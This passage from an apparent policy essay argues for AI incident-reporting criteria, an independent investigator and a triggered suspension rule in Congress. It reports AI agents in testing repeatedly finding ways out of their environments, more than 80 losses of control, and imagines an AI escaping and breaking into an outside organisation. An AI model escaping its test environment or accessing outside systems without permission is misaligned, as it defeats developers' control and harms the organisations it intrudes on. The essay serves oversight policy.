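Two of their criteria would have helped in the summer of 2026. The first escalates some events before anyone is harmed, including a developer losing control of its AI. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The second counts small incidents together if they share a cause, as European financial regulation already does for computer failures. The early signs at OpenAI each looked manageable, but together they showed that the agents kept finding ways out.

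The researchers tested their criteria on already notable cases that they had selected themselves. The test can therefore show which serious incidents the criteria miss, but not how many false alarms they would cause. OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control during testing. If every developer reported every such event within three days, officials could easily overlook a serious one. A short notice for minor events and a full report for a cluster of them would reduce that problem.

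Someone also has to investigate incidents. Wijk and colleagues explained the agents' behaviour well, but they depended on OpenAI for access. Congress could create an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, with the right to demand records and publish its findings. A new bipartisan House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly by drawing on its members' contacts in industry and government. That could help Congress understand an incident in its first days, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it would depend on what companies chose to tell it.

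Legislators can also test a draft law by asking what it would have required on each day of a past incident. Doing this for the Kill Switch Act would quickly reveal the problem with excluding structured tests. One solution would be to end the exclusion when an AI agent leaves the test environment and reaches an outside computer without permission.

Congress could also pass a rule now that takes effect only after a defined event. For example, once an independent investigator confirmed that an AI system had escaped and broken into an outside organisation, all developers of similar systems might have to suspend comparable tests until they showed that their safeguards worked. This would give rivals a reason to care about one another's safety, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. It might also tempt a company to hide an escape, so the penalty for concealment would have to exceed the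 cost of the suspension. Companies would probably resist such a rule less before an incident than after one, when they would know whose tests it would stop.
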